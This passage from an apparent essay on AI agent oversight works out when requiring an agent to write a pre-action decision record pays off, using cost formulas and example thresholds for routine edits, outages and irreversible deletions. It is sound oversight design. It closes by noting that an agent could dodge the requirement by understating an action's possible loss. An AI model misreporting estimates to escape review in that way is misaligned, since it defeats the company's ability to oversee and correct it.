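Measuring q directly would take a huge trial. A record that cuts the rate of bad fixes from 5% to 4.8% only breaks even, and to detect that difference reliably, a company would need about 144,000 fixes with the requirement and as many without it. An easier method is to replay old cases on a copy of the system. If the record stops 20 of 200 past failures, it prevents about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The company should also replay successful fixes to estimate d. If the record leads to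 100 needless ten-minute questions in 1,000 successful fixes, d is about one minute.

### Routine, urgent and irreversible actions

The bar for q varies greatly from one type of action to another. These figures are illustrations, in minutes of staff time:

| Action | Possible loss (L) | Cost of the record (c) | Worse decisions (d) | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit that is easy to undo | 20 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
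| Fix in the main example | 2,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Urgent repair during an outage | 2,000 | 63 | 1 | 3.2% |
| Deleting the only copy of some data | 200,000 | 30 | 1 | 0.016% |

To justify its cost on the routine edit, the record would have to prevent a mistake one time in five, which is implausible for an agent that usually gets such edits right. The company would do better to spend the money on an undo button or an automatic test.

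In the urgent case, each minute of the outage wastes 20 minutes of staff time, so a three-minute pause for a person to read the record wastes 60 minutes, plus the reader's three. If software checks the record instead and the agent takes ten seconds to write it, the delay wastes about three minutes of staff time, and q has to exceed only about 0.2%. The company could also prepare estimates for common emergencies in advance.

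For the deletion, half an hour of careful reading is worthwhile if it prevents one loss in about 6,500 actions. But the agent's probability is likely to be the weakest part of the record, because there are too few past cases to check it against. The reviewer may learn more from the list of what could go wrong and the evidence that another copy exists. Sometimes it is better to ban the agent from taking the action at all. If letting the agent make the deletion saves an engineer 15 minutes but adds a 0.1% chance of losing the data, the average loss is 200 minutes. The company can then keep the agent away from such actions, as Dayos does.

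### Comparing the three forms

A report-only record can prevent a loss if writing it changes the agent's choice or if someone reads it in time. The first effect may be small, since models scored about the same on exam questions whether or not they had to answer, state their confidence and decide in a single response. Reading each record before the agent acts takes three minutes. A company that reads one record in 20 afterwards spends an average of 0.15 minutes per action, but it reads those records too late to prevent the losses in them. Reading them is worthwhile only if the company uses what it learns to correct the agent's later decisions.

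Nobody has to read the estimates under a binding rule, so c can be close to zero, but d can be much larger. In the earlier example of 200 fixes rated at 90%, the rule lost three minutes per fix because the agent couldn't act on what its numbers left out. If d is three minutes, the record takes 0.1 minutes and the possible loss is 200 minutes, q would have to exceed about 1.6% for the rule to be worthwhile.

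External calculation also costs little per action, but somebody has to build and maintain the program. If that costs F and the company uses it for n actions, it pays when:

n(qL − c − d) > F

Suppose the program takes a week (2,400 minutes) to build and prevents the 2,000-minute loss in 0.5% of cases. With c at 0.1 and d at 1, it saves a net 8.9 minutes per action on average and makes up for its build time after about 270 actions. It would not be worth building for a decision that comes up ten times a year, unless the possible loss were much larger.

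A company can also use the formula to decide which actions need a record. If it expects a record to prevent the loss in 0.5% of cases, and c and d add up to four minutes, it should require a record when the possible loss is at least 800 minutes. The company should set the possible loss for each type of action itself, because an agent that made its own estimate could avoid the requirement by writing 700 minutes.
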